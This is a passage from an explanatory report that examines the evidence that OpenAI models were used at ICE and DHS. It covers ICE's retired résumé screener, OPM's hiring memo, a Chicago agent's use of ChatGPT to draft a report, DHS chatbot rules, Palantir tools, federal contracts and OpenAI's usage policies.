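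The link to the inventory entry is weaker. ICE might have turned Goetz's fall trial into the official screener in January. It might equally have dropped that tool because of the error and started again with GPT-4, which would explain why the new screener was still being tested. FedScoop wrote that it was "not clear" whether the two tools were the same. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained to FedScoop that inventory descriptions leave questions open when they include less than people have heard about how a tool is used in practice.

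No public source shows that GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model caused the training error, so blaming OpenAI for sending untrained officers into the field is speculation. QuitGPT's sentence about the résumé screener doesn't depend on OpenAI having caused the error.

### The August 2026 hiring memo

ICE had labeled its résumé screener high-impact. In August 2026, after ICE had retired the tool, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that they often didn't need that label for AI in hiring. OPM said that agencies had been "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard, and that the government took an average of 87 days to hire someone, compared with a target of 80.

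OPM's director, Scott Kupor, issued the guidance in a memo. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category under the memo. That summary is accurate, but the memo attaches conditions that are demanding for a tool that scores people.

Under OMB's rules, AI that screens job applicants is presumed to be high-impact. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, argues that an agency can generally overcome the presumption if an official independently reviews the evidence and makes the decision on that basis. The AI's output is then not a principal basis for the decision, because the official's own review justifies it. For a tool that scores candidates, he sets out what this involves:

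- The official reviews and certifies both the scoring guide for the job and the results.
- The official reviews the whole application, not just the AI's summary, and would reach the same result from the original documents.
- The reasons for the decision point to specific evidence in the application.
- Each score can be traced to the scoring guide and the applicant's own answers, so that the official can confirm it.

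Kupor says that an agency must treat an AI tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve whatever it produces, even if the agency's procedures call for human review. He says the same of tools whose scores nobody can trace. He asks for particular care with recommendations to reject someone.

These conditions would use up much of the time that Goetz said AI had saved. If an official has to read every application in full, at about four minutes each, 60,000 applications will again take two years of labor. The memo calls for checking samples to establish that a basic screening tool is accurate, but only in addition to the official's review. An agency can still meet Kupor's test and save time if AI finds the relevant passages so that the official reads faster, but not if the official skips the reading.

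ICE's label was therefore consistent with the memo if recruiters relied on the scores. Goetz's remark about human validation doesn't show whether they did. Even if he meant the same tool, human validation could be either an independent reading or a quick approval.

The memo is advisory. Kupor writes that it reflects OPM's views, that OMB's rules prevail if the two conflict, and that each agency must make its own decision and document it for its chief AI officer. Agencies that give an AI tool a lower label must still check that it applies veterans' preference correctly and accommodates people with disabilities, keep records that auditors can follow, and give applicants a way to have a finding of ineligibility reconsidered.

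The high-impact label greatly affects what the public can learn, however, because agencies have to answer the inventory's risk questions only for high-impact uses. If ICE adopts another résumé screener and decides that it is not high-impact, applicants will be able to find out even less about it than about the one ICE retired.

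## Other evidence of OpenAI models at ICE and Homeland Security

Apart from the résumé screener, the strongest evidence linking an OpenAI product to immigration enforcement is a video of an agent in Chicago asking ChatGPT to write a report. However, he probably worked for the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, not ICE. Most of the remaining evidence concerns software whose underlying model is unknown.

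| Evidence, from firmest to weakest | Link to OpenAI | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Body-camera video, October 2025 | ChatGPT is visible on a phone | one agent, probably Border Patrol |
| DHS rules for staff, 2023–2025 | DHS allowed ChatGPT, then banned it | employees across DHS |
| Pilot projects, 2024 | OpenAI was one of three partners | ICE and two other DHS agencies |
| DHSChat | model not named | employees across DHS |
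| Translation tool | runs on Microsoft Azure, which also sells OpenAI's models | ICE |
| Palantir's tip processing and ELITE | "commercially available" models | ICE |
| STELLA | models undecided in September 2026 | still in development |

### The Chicago body-camera video

In the fall of 2025, ICE officers and Border Patrol agents carried out a crackdown in the Chicago area called Operation Midway Blitz. Journalists, protesters and clergy sued over the agents' use of tear gas, pepper balls and other force. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (Ellis, 2025), a 233-page opinion issued on November 20, federal district judge Sara Ellis found that body-camera footage repeatedly contradicted agents' written reports.

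In a footnote, Ellis observed that at least one agent had asked ChatGPT to compile "a narrative for a report" from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. The footnote accompanied her reasons for not relying on a declaration by Daniel Parra, a senior Border Patrol official, who had taken much of it from agents' use-of-force reports. She reasoned that if agents were using ChatGPT to write those reports, this further damaged their credibility and might explain the reports' inaccuracies. She did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error.

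The plaintiffs' lawyers released the video a few days later. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Bodycam footage from Operation Midway Blitz released* (2025), the agent was typing on his phone in the passenger seat of a vehicle at 8:48 a.m. on October 3. One of his messages read "Long format like yesterday's," so he had probably done this before. ChatGPT generated a long narrative modeled on a "go-by," or sample report, with a note that it had included the identifiers from documents he provided. The images Ellis mentioned may have been photographs of those documents.

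The first-person narrative starts at 8:40 that morning, at the address of a Home Depot in Cicero, just outside Chicago. The agent sees a man "loitering while seated in a vehicle," approaches him because of his behavior, and begins a "consensual encounter." The agent in the video did not scroll further.

The visible text therefore describes a stop, not a use of force. But Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2025), in *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*, reported for Chicago's ABC station that the agent was writing a use-of-force report. He may have been, if the narrative went on to describe force, but neither the footnote nor the visible text establishes it.

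A report of a stop can still have legal consequences. In American law, a "consensual encounter" is one in which the person is free to leave, and officers don't need any suspicion to start one. The footage the Tribune described doesn't settle whether the agent supplied that phrase and ChatGPT only tidied up his account, or whether ChatGPT added a legal justification for an event it had no way of observing.

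Experts who spoke to the Associated Press were alarmed. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, quoted Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, as saying the agent was "begging it to make up facts." Adams explained that courts judge force partly by how the situation looked to the officer, so a report needs that officer's own perceptions and thoughts. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University's law school was concerned that an agent who uploads images to the public version of ChatGPT loses control of them.

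The experts were responding to Ellis's description because the video was not yet public. Besides giving ChatGPT a sentence and some pictures, the agent had pointed it to an earlier report. That makes some kinds of fabrication less likely, but a chatbot told to follow an earlier report may copy its reasons for stopping someone into the new one.

DHS did not respond to the Associated Press or the ABC station, so it is unclear whether the agent filed the narrative, corrected it first or had permission to use ChatGPT.

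### ICE or Border Patrol

Ellis did not identify the agent's agency. Several pieces of evidence point to the Border Patrol:

- **Border Patrol cameras:** Kyle Harvick, a CBP official, testified that Border Patrol agents in the operation had body cameras. He put their number in the Chicago area at 201, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief leading CBP's part of the operation, later said that about 99% of CBP agents had them.
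- **ICE cameras:** Shawn Byers, an ICE official, testified that ICE's Chicago field officers were not issued cameras, as Bloomberg Government's *Border Patrol’s Bovino to Be Deposed in Chicago Protest Suit* (2025) reported. He also did not believe that any of the special response officers ICE had sent to Chicago had them.
- **The narrative:** ChatGPT's text put the agent in full uniform "with visible identifiers" and mentioned an unmarked government vehicle. This closely resembles a CBP description, quoted by Ellis, of the Border Patrol teams that made arrests in the operation.

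The agent's hand covered part of the narrative's phrase about his uniform, so the hidden words may have included the agency's name.

This evidence isn't proof, because ICE could have brought in officers with cameras from other cities, or the agent could have belonged to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigation branch. ICE told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that it had found no body-camera footage from the operation. But the foundation complained in *ICE claims no body camera footage from Chicago* that ICE had searched only its arrest and deportation branch, so the reply doesn't rule out HSI.

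Secondary sources are inconsistent about the agent's agency. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline about "ICE agents," although the story referred to immigration agents. The AI Incident Database's *Bodycam Footage Reportedly Contradicted Purportedly ChatGPT-Generated Use-of-Force Narrative by Immigration Agent* calls him a Border Patrol agent but also lists ICE among the organizations that deployed ChatGPT. Its summary also attributes to Ellis a finding that several AI-assisted reports conflicted with the footage, but she identified one use of ChatGPT and did not compare that narrative with video of the encounter.

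The video is a better source for the incident than Ellis's opinion, which no longer has legal force. The day before she published the opinion, an appeals court suspended her order restricting the agents. She dismissed the case in January 2026, at the plaintiffs' request, after the operation had apparently ended. On March 5, the appeals court vacated both the order and her factual findings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. The majority called the order "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect," as Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reported. Those objections concern the order's scope and don't cast doubt on what the video shows.

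### DHS's rules on chatbots

The agent was probably breaking DHS's rules. DHS began letting employees use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in 2023, but only with publicly available information, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). Michael Boyce, who ran the department's team of AI specialists, wrote that thousands of employees had received training. An archived version of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* lists the approved purposes as writing first drafts for a person to review, doing research with open sources, and preparing for briefings and meetings.

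DHS reversed this policy in 2025. Its chief information officer, Antoine McCord, sent employees a memo prohibiting commercial tools such as ChatGPT and telling the technology offices of DHS's agencies to start restricting access. He called the earlier guidance "outdated," according to CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025), which reported the memo in early June. Later in June, Murray (2025) told Coast Guard members in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* that they could no longer use ChatGPT for work.

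The Chicago video dates from about four months after the memo. DHS could have relaxed the ban by then or made an exception for the agent, but there is no public sign of either. The older rule would not have allowed what he did, because details of a stop he had just made were not publicly available. Blocking a website on government computers does not block it on an employee's personal phone, and it isn't known who owned the phone in the video.

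The old rules are good evidence that ICE staff were allowed to use ChatGPT between 2023 and mid-2025. Thousands of employees were trained across DHS, so some at ICE very likely used it. But the rules limited them to drafting and research with public material, so they were not permitted to use it to handle immigration cases. The inventory would not show how many ICE employees used it, because agencies can report ordinary office uses collectively.

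### DHSChat

McCord directed employees to DHS's own tools instead, including a chatbot called DHSChat. The department had launched it in December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users in ten of its agencies. By June 2025 it was open to everyone in the Coast Guard.

Government Executive (2024), citing Boyce's announcement, reported that DHSChat relies on the same underlying capabilities as commercial tools such as ChatGPT, but that DHS developed it internally and runs it in a closed environment. The comparison with ChatGPT suggests a link to OpenAI but doesn't establish that DHSChat uses an OpenAI model, since Claude and Gemini can also summarize a report or draft a memo.

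"Developed internally" probably refers to the chat program and its security, since training a competitive language model from scratch costs far more than a government office would normally spend on a staff chatbot. DHS most likely built DHSChat around another organization's model. DHS could have bought an OpenAI model through Microsoft, but Boyce's announcement is equally consistent with a model from Anthropic or Meta. Even if DHSChat used an OpenAI model, that would show only that DHS employees had a general office assistant.

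### The 2024 pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, DHS announced three AI pilot projects in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This was a public link between OpenAI and the department almost two years before QuitGPT. Del Valle, in *Homeland Security is testing AI to help with immigration, trafficking investigations*, described the projects for The Verge:

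- HSI, the ICE branch, would use large language models to search large stores of data and summarize investigative reports, particularly in cases involving fentanyl or child exploitation.
- US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which screens asylum seekers, would train its officers with chatbots that played the applicant in mock interviews.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would help local governments write plans for reducing the damage from disasters.

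With three companies and three projects, DHS seems to have assigned one company to each, but Del Valle did not say how it divided them. The best clue about ICE's project comes from OODAloop's *Dept of Homeland Security Embraces AI* (2024), which reported that the HSI system was to use "open-source technologies." When DHS announced the results later that year, it promised that HSI would keep testing "open-source models," according to FedScoop.

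This suggests that the open-source model in HSI's tests was Meta's. Developers of models loosely called open-source publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that other people can run the model on their own computers. Meta did this with its Llama models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading language models private and sold access to them, so GPT-4 could not have been the open-source model.

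Based on public descriptions, ICE's part of the project more likely involved Meta's technology than OpenAI's, though HSI might have compared an open model with a closed one or chosen an open model from a company outside the partnership. OpenAI's model may have gone to FEMA or USCIS. If it went to USCIS, OpenAI would have helped train officers who interview asylum seekers. That is immigration work, but USCIS is separate from ICE, and the applicants in the exercise were simulated.

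The pilots are therefore weak evidence for a claim about ICE, even though an announcement naming OpenAI, DHS and immigration looks like strong evidence. The pilots were also tests, and the 2024 announcements don't show which systems DHS was still using when the boycott began.

### Palantir's tip processing

ICE's inventory describes two language-model tools that are much more closely tied to enforcement than a résumé screener is. ICE bought both from Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses. Neither inventory entry names the model.

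One tool processes tips that the public sends to ICE over the web. It started on May 2, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* explains what it does:

1. Someone submits a tip, in any language.
2. The language model writes a short summary in English, called a BLUF, for "bottom line up front."
3. The model recommends a category for the case from a list that HSI has drawn up in advance.
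4. An analyst reads the summary before going through the details. If the tip isn't in English, the analyst can click a button to translate a fuller summary of the alleged violation.
5. The tip line team uses the recommended categories to find urgent cases sooner.

ICE rated the tool as not high-impact. The model doesn't decide whether to investigate anyone, but it influences which tips staff see first and what they expect to find in them. A bad summary of a tip in Spanish could mislead an analyst who doesn't read Spanish, and a miscategorized tip might wait. The entry does not include an error rate for summarizing or categorizing tips.

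### ELITE

The other Palantir tool, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), helps officers find people. ICE began using it on June 7, 2025. Criminal records and warrants often contain addresses in untidy text that ordinary software has trouble reading. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a language model extracts the addresses, and the system standardizes them and adds them to leads. Officers then decide which leads they can act on and share those with other ICE offices to coordinate operations. The data comes from several sources, including ICE's main enforcement database.

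DHS's inventory lists ELITE as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. ICE justifies this by saying that the AI produces only addresses, that officers check them, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. This reasonably describes the model's clerical task, but the address determines whose door officers knock on, and an outdated one could take them to a family with no connection to the case. Strikingly, the résumé screener, which affected people applying to work for ICE, received the stricter label.

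The model that ELITE uses is unnamed. If it were OpenAI's, that would be far more serious for the boycott than the résumé screener, because OpenAI's technology would be helping ICE locate people to arrest.

### Why "commercially available" does not mean OpenAI

In both Palantir entries, ICE describes the models as "commercially available large language models" that their providers had trained on public data. ICE did no additional training. This description rules out a model that ICE built itself, but little else. It could refer to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which all sell access to theirs, or to an open model such as Llama, which a company can build into a commercial product.

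The vendor field doesn't show whose models the tools use, since ICE bought them from Palantir, whose software can work with models from several developers, including OpenAI. Palantir could also switch models without ICE having to change the description. Both entries use the plural "models," so more than one company may be involved.

OpenAI is a plausible supplier because it is one of the largest sellers of language models, but that is a guess based on market share and would apply to almost any government chatbot. ICE didn't name a model, but the inventory form doesn't ask for one, so the omission isn't evidence that ICE was hiding OpenAI's involvement.

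ICE's Azure-based translation tool does not necessarily use OpenAI's models either. Microsoft also sells its own translation software on Azure, and it offered that software for years before ChatGPT existed. Establishing a connection to OpenAI would require the name of the Azure service the tool uses, which might appear in a contract, an invoice or the tool's technical documents.

### STELLA

STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents), ICE's planned platform for language models, could eventually make the agency's suppliers harder to identify. The inventory calls it an "AI assistant," but ICE's reply to FedScoop's records request described a software development platform for programmers. They would get security checks, logs, access to language models, and isolated environments for building and testing software, all within ICE's own cloud system, Wilkinson reported. They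 could also experiment with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

ICE expected a first release of STELLA in summer 2026. It was still choosing models in September, so STELLA isn't yet evidence that any company is involved. ICE did not tell FedScoop what agency data the tool used or how often it made mistakes.

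ICE says that once programmers start building on STELLA, it may update the existing inventory entry or add new ones. The public could learn from a separate entry that ICE had built, for example, a new résumé screener, but a single updated entry could cover several tools running on different models under the name "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant."

### The October 2026 AI policy

DHS's latest AI directive took effect in September 2026, and the department quietly released it in October. It governs how DHS's agencies buy and use AI, whoever made the model. It mostly follows a January 2025 version, which replaced an August 2023 policy, according to FedScoop. The 2025 version applied even to AI in intelligence work and national security systems, CDO Magazine reported. Agencies can leave those systems out of the public inventory.

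The directive still bans using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals, or for improper predictions of their emotions or future behavior. But the chief AI officer can waive any part of the directive, including this ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, has no expiration date and can stay secret from Congress and the public.

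The ban could soon affect a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September. The company's services would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behavior in advance. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess whether any AI used under the contract was consistent with the directive. A use that failed that assessment could still go ahead with a waiver. The reporting on the contract does not connect it to OpenAI.

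Another provision directs DHS to share its custom code, models and use cases across the department and the rest of the government. Bowman thought this could improve transparency, because DHS is also supposed to publish AI code as open-source software. But he worried that one agency would adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different purpose. If this happens often, it will be hard to tell who is using a model from who originally bought it, and an OpenAI tool acquired by USCIS or FEMA could end up at ICE.

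On paper, a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, including the inventory requirement and OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, still called the waiver power "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through," because she expects any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict. DHS could not properly use a waiver to keep a tool like the résumé screener off the public inventory, but it could, without telling anyone, grant one for how ICE uses the tool.

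## OpenAI's federal contracts, usage rules and statements about ICE

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to federal agencies and works directly for the Pentagon, but there is no known public record of a contract between the company and ICE. ICE could have used GPT-4 without a contract with OpenAI by buying access through Microsoft or a contractor. OpenAI's rules allowed employers to score résumés with its models as long as a person reviewed the decisions. Sam Altman told his staff in January 2026 that ICE was "going too far," but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have commented publicly on the résumé screener.

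### What OpenAI sold to the government

These are OpenAI's main publicly known federal agreements from 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Buyer | What OpenAI provides | Price or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 2025 | Defense Department | AI prototypes | ceiling of $200 million, about $2 million committed |
| August 6, 2025 | any agency in the executive branch | ChatGPT Enterprise for a year | $1 per agency |
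| October 16, 2025 | US Cyber Command | "AI platform training" | $3.5 million |
| February 9, 2026 | Defense Department | a custom ChatGPT for unclassified work | not published |
| February 27, 2026 | Defense Department | models for classified networks | not published |
| September 10, 2026 | federal, state, local and tribal governments | ChatGPT, paid for by use | half the normal price |

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged for each participating agency to pay $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations (GSA, 2025). OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described this as "essentially no cost." Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price,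 an agency with 20,000 users would have paid about $3.8 million a year.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, warned that the real costs of such offers come later, because agencies get used to a tool and have less bargaining power when the discount ends. FedScoop quoted her paper in *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

The replacement for the $1 deal is less generous. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that it runs from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028 and that agencies pay for what they use. Usage is counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. GSA negotiated a 50% discount with no minimum purchase. OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user and put the eligible public workforce at about 23 million people, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).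 OpenAI now earns more when agencies use ChatGPT more, whereas heavy use under the $1 deal only raised its costs.

OpenAI (2025) described the $200 million in its Pentagon contract as a ceiling. The government had committed only $1,999,998, or 1% of that, at signing, according to *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. HigherGov's procurement record, *HQ08832590012*, last modified in March 2026, still shows about $2 million committed. It lists a potential value of $1,999,999, one dollar more than the amount committed at signing, and an end date of June 2027, extended from June 2026.

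According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the Cyber Command award was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes the award as a one-year agreement for training.

In February 2026, OpenAI began offering the Pentagon a custom ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a platform for three million civilian and military staff. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists office uses such as summarizing policies and drafting contracts. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI reached the agreement on classified networks that set off the boycott's fastest growth.

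### The limits in the Pentagon agreement

In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company named three uses it would not allow:

- mass domestic surveillance
- directing autonomous weapons
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems

The contract language OpenAI published is looser than this list. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law." That 1878 act generally bars the armed forces from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution authorizes it. If the military lawfully helped ICE with an operation, this clause would not stop the military from using OpenAI's models to do so.

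On March 2, three days after the agreement, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents. Many of the people ICE wants to deport are neither, so the ban would not protect them.

OpenAI argues that it doesn't have to rely on the contract alone, because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, involves employees with security clearances, and can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that the limits would hold. OpenAI published only selected passages of the contract, so outsiders can't check how the rest affects those limits.

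The agreement binds the Pentagon, not DHS. If ICE uses an OpenAI model, the limits come from whatever terms ICE or its supplier accepted.

### The search for an ICE or DHS contract

A search of procurement listings and news reports found no contract between OpenAI and either ICE or DHS. It found two direct awards to OpenAI, for the AI prototypes and the Cyber Command training, both from the Pentagon. DHS did announce pilot projects with OpenAI in 2024, so the two presumably had some agreement then.

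OpenAI's lists of customers don't include DHS. In June 2025 the company named the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. In September 2026 its federal examples were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This is only mild evidence that OpenAI doesn't work for ICE, because a company might prefer not to advertise such work.

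The absence of a record is also weaker evidence than it would be for a contract to build a detention center. Both of OpenAI's Pentagon awards are "other transaction agreements," which fall outside normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson says USAspending, the government's public spending website, omits these agreements. The government used to disclose them on another site, but in late February 2026 it began redirecting that site to one that requires an account. For ordinary contracts, a full query of USAspending could still find a sale to DHS, especially one under a reseller's name.

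The databases can also contain false records. Poulson reported that a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, had inserted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system. A record of a $1 payment to OpenAI is therefore not enough to show that an agency took the $1 offer.

No public record shows that DHS took the offer. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products under GSA's discounts, which covered several companies, but GSA did not name the buyers. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop only that the program had started partnerships with "dozens of federal organizations." Some agencies also used the discounts as a starting point to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026), so a list of GSA's buyers would not necessarily show whether DHS had a deal with OpenAI.

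DHS had banned commercial chatbots a few months before the offer began, so it was a less likely buyer. It might still have accepted ChatGPT Enterprise, which has stronger data protection because OpenAI does not train its models on those customers' data.

ICE probably didn't get access to GPT-4 for its résumé screener through the offer. ChatGPT no longer ran on GPT-4 by then, and a tool like the screener would normally use the API, which OpenAI sells separately. Even if DHS did sign up, it would have paid OpenAI a dollar.

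### Using GPT-4 without a contract with OpenAI

Agencies can also get OpenAI's technology through intermediaries other than Microsoft. OpenAI says its models are available to them through Amazon's government cloud. Resellers can supply it too. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* advertised the GSA offer, and spending records for such an order might list Carahsoft as the seller. *Leidos, OpenAI Partner To Deploy AI Across Federal Agencies* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Leidos, a large federal contractor, announced plans in January 2026 to bring OpenAI's models into its government customers' work.

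ICE started using the résumé screener in the same month as the Leidos announcement, but nothing else connects the two. FedScoop's account of the inventory entry does not name a vendor. ICE may not have asked for GPT-4, since GAO found that companies sometimes brought AI to agencies that had stated no requirement for it.

OpenAI would have earned very little from the screener by any of these routes. Its original list price for GPT-4 was $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Suppose ICE scored 60,000 résumés, the number of applications Goetz mentioned in November 2025. If each took 2,000 tokens of input, including the instructions, and 300 tokens of output, the total would be $4,680, which is what 234 ChatGPT subscribers pay in a month. ICE may have scored far more or far fewer résumés, but even ten times as many would have cost less than $50,000. If the sale went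 through Microsoft, OpenAI would have received only part of the money.

OpenAI also has less control over a sale through another company. It can suspend a direct customer that breaks its rules, but when an agency uses OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft runs the service, Quartz reported in 2024. Microsoft also has its own rules for customers. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI can make Microsoft drop a particular agency. OpenAI may not have known that ICE was using GPT-4 until DHS published the inventory.

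From November 20, 2026, a business that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs OpenAI's approval. A company does not need approval merely for building a model into its own application, such as a résumé screener.

### OpenAI in the government-wide inventory

The résumé screener was a tiny part of the government's use of AI. OMB's combined 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies rated 445 of them high-impact. They had retired about 9% of the total, FedScoop reported, so dropping a tool is not unusual.

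No one has published a count of entries that name OpenAI. Government Executive counted 102 that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that used Anthropic's Claude. Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models but also uses others, so the 102 entries can't be treated as an OpenAI total.

Searching the inventory for "OpenAI," "ChatGPT" and "GPT" would give only a minimum count of OpenAI tools, because it would miss those whose entries name only a contractor or a cloud service. It would also miss some ordinary chatbot use, because several agencies listed their commercial AI products in a separate inventory for 2025.

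Government Executive reported an increase of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reported an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. The two outlets probably relied on different versions of the 2024 list.

### OpenAI's usage rules in January 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on October 29, 2025. OpenAI's list of changes shows no revision until October 2026, so the same rules applied from the screener's reported start until its retirement. The rules restricted how customers could use the models but did not exclude ICE or any other agency as a customer.

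Four of the rules bear on hiring, law enforcement or surveillance:

- Customers could not automate "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review." The sensitive areas included employment, migration, law enforcement and essential government services.
- They needed OpenAI's approval to use its services for national security or intelligence.
- They could not evaluate or classify people by their social behavior, personal traits or biometric data. OpenAI gave social scoring and profiling as examples.
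- They could not collect, monitor or profile people's private information without authorization, run real-time biometric identification in public, or predict that someone would commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits.

The rule on human review is the most relevant to the résumé screener. Hiring is on the list of sensitive areas, and DHS's high-impact label suggests that the scores heavily influenced decisions. Goetz's remark about human validation doesn't establish whether a person reviewed each decision, which would comply with the rule, or the software rejected people by itself, which would break it.

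The rule would have been harder to apply if recruiters had read only the 5,000 applications with the highest scores. A person would have reviewed every hire, but most applicants would have been rejected on their score alone. OpenAI did not define "human review" in the policy. Rejecting an applicant is surely also a decision about employment, so ICE would probably have broken the rule.

OpenAI probably did not intend its ban on classifying people by personal traits to cover all scoring of job applicants, though a broad reading could include it. OpenAI lists employment among the areas where automation is acceptable with human review, and that rule would have little to cover if evaluating applicants were banned.

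ICE probably did not need OpenAI's approval either. The 2025 rule applied to national security and intelligence, not to law enforcement. DHS listed the screener publicly, so the department evidently did not consider it a national security system.

If ICE bought GPT-4 through Azure, Microsoft's rules would have mattered more than OpenAI's. Microsoft prohibits decisions that affect employment opportunities "without appropriate human oversight," which is similar to OpenAI's rule. It also requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and continuously. ICE's use of the screener before finishing testing seems hard to reconcile with that requirement. These terms date from April 2025, and nobody has established that the tool ran on Azure.

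OpenAI's rules on surveillance would matter more for ICE's other tools. ELITE, Palantir's software for finding people, uses an unnamed model. If that model were OpenAI's, whether the ban on collecting private information applied would depend on whose authorization counts, which OpenAI did not explain. ICE could say that the law authorizes it to gather addresses, but the people it is looking for have not agreed to this.

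OpenAI gave more detail in July 2026, when *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles for its current and future work with law enforcement. The principles rule out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention, and require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal." Their definition of mass domestic surveillance covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including immigrants without permanent residence, whom the wording added to the Pentagon agreement does not cover. OpenAI did not mention ICE or DHS.

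OpenAI built these principles into its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026. Customers now also need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement uses. The company also extended the human review rule from decisions to any step that materially affects a person's interests, which would more clearly cover a low score that left an application unread. ICE had retired the résumé screener by the time the policies took effect.

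### What OpenAI and Altman said about ICE

Altman criticized ICE in a Slack message to OpenAI's staff on January 26, 2026, two days after federal officers killed Alex Pretti. Munis (2026), in *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE ‘is going too far’ while praising Trump*, quotes the message from a transcript that The New York Times obtained. Altman wrote that there was "a big difference between deporting violent criminals and what's happening now." He also called Trump "a very strong leader" and said he hoped Trump would unite the country. Bloomberg Government's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026) confirmed the criticism of ICE through a person familiar with the note.

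In replies to the message, Altman said he had spoken to administration officials that day. He had also done so in the fall, when he tried to persuade Trump not to send a large immigration operation to San Francisco. He told staff that OpenAI would not make "a lot of performative statements" about safety or politics.

The published parts of the message don't mention contracts with ICE or the résumé screener. Altman wrote it two days before DHS published its inventory, when there was no public controversy about the screener yet for him to avoid. But more than 450 technology workers, including some from OpenAI, had already signed a letter asking their companies to cancel all contracts with ICE, according to People of Color in Tech (2026).

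Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct, telling NBC News that his company had "no current contracts with ICE." Altman is not known to have said the same about OpenAI. Even if he had, that wouldn't contradict the inventory entry, because ICE could have bought GPT-4 from another company. Amodei's statement also doesn't rule out ICE using Claude through a contractor.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to QuitGPT's claim about ICE. Early in the boycott, Particle News, an automated news digest, reported that the company had not commented on the campaign. Gizmodo had already asked OpenAI in January about its new partner Leidos, which also works for DHS, but had received no answer by the time it published, according to a copy of the story that highplainsdem posted on a forum, *OpenAI is now partnering with a major federal contractor*.

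## How the campaign described and argued from ICE's use

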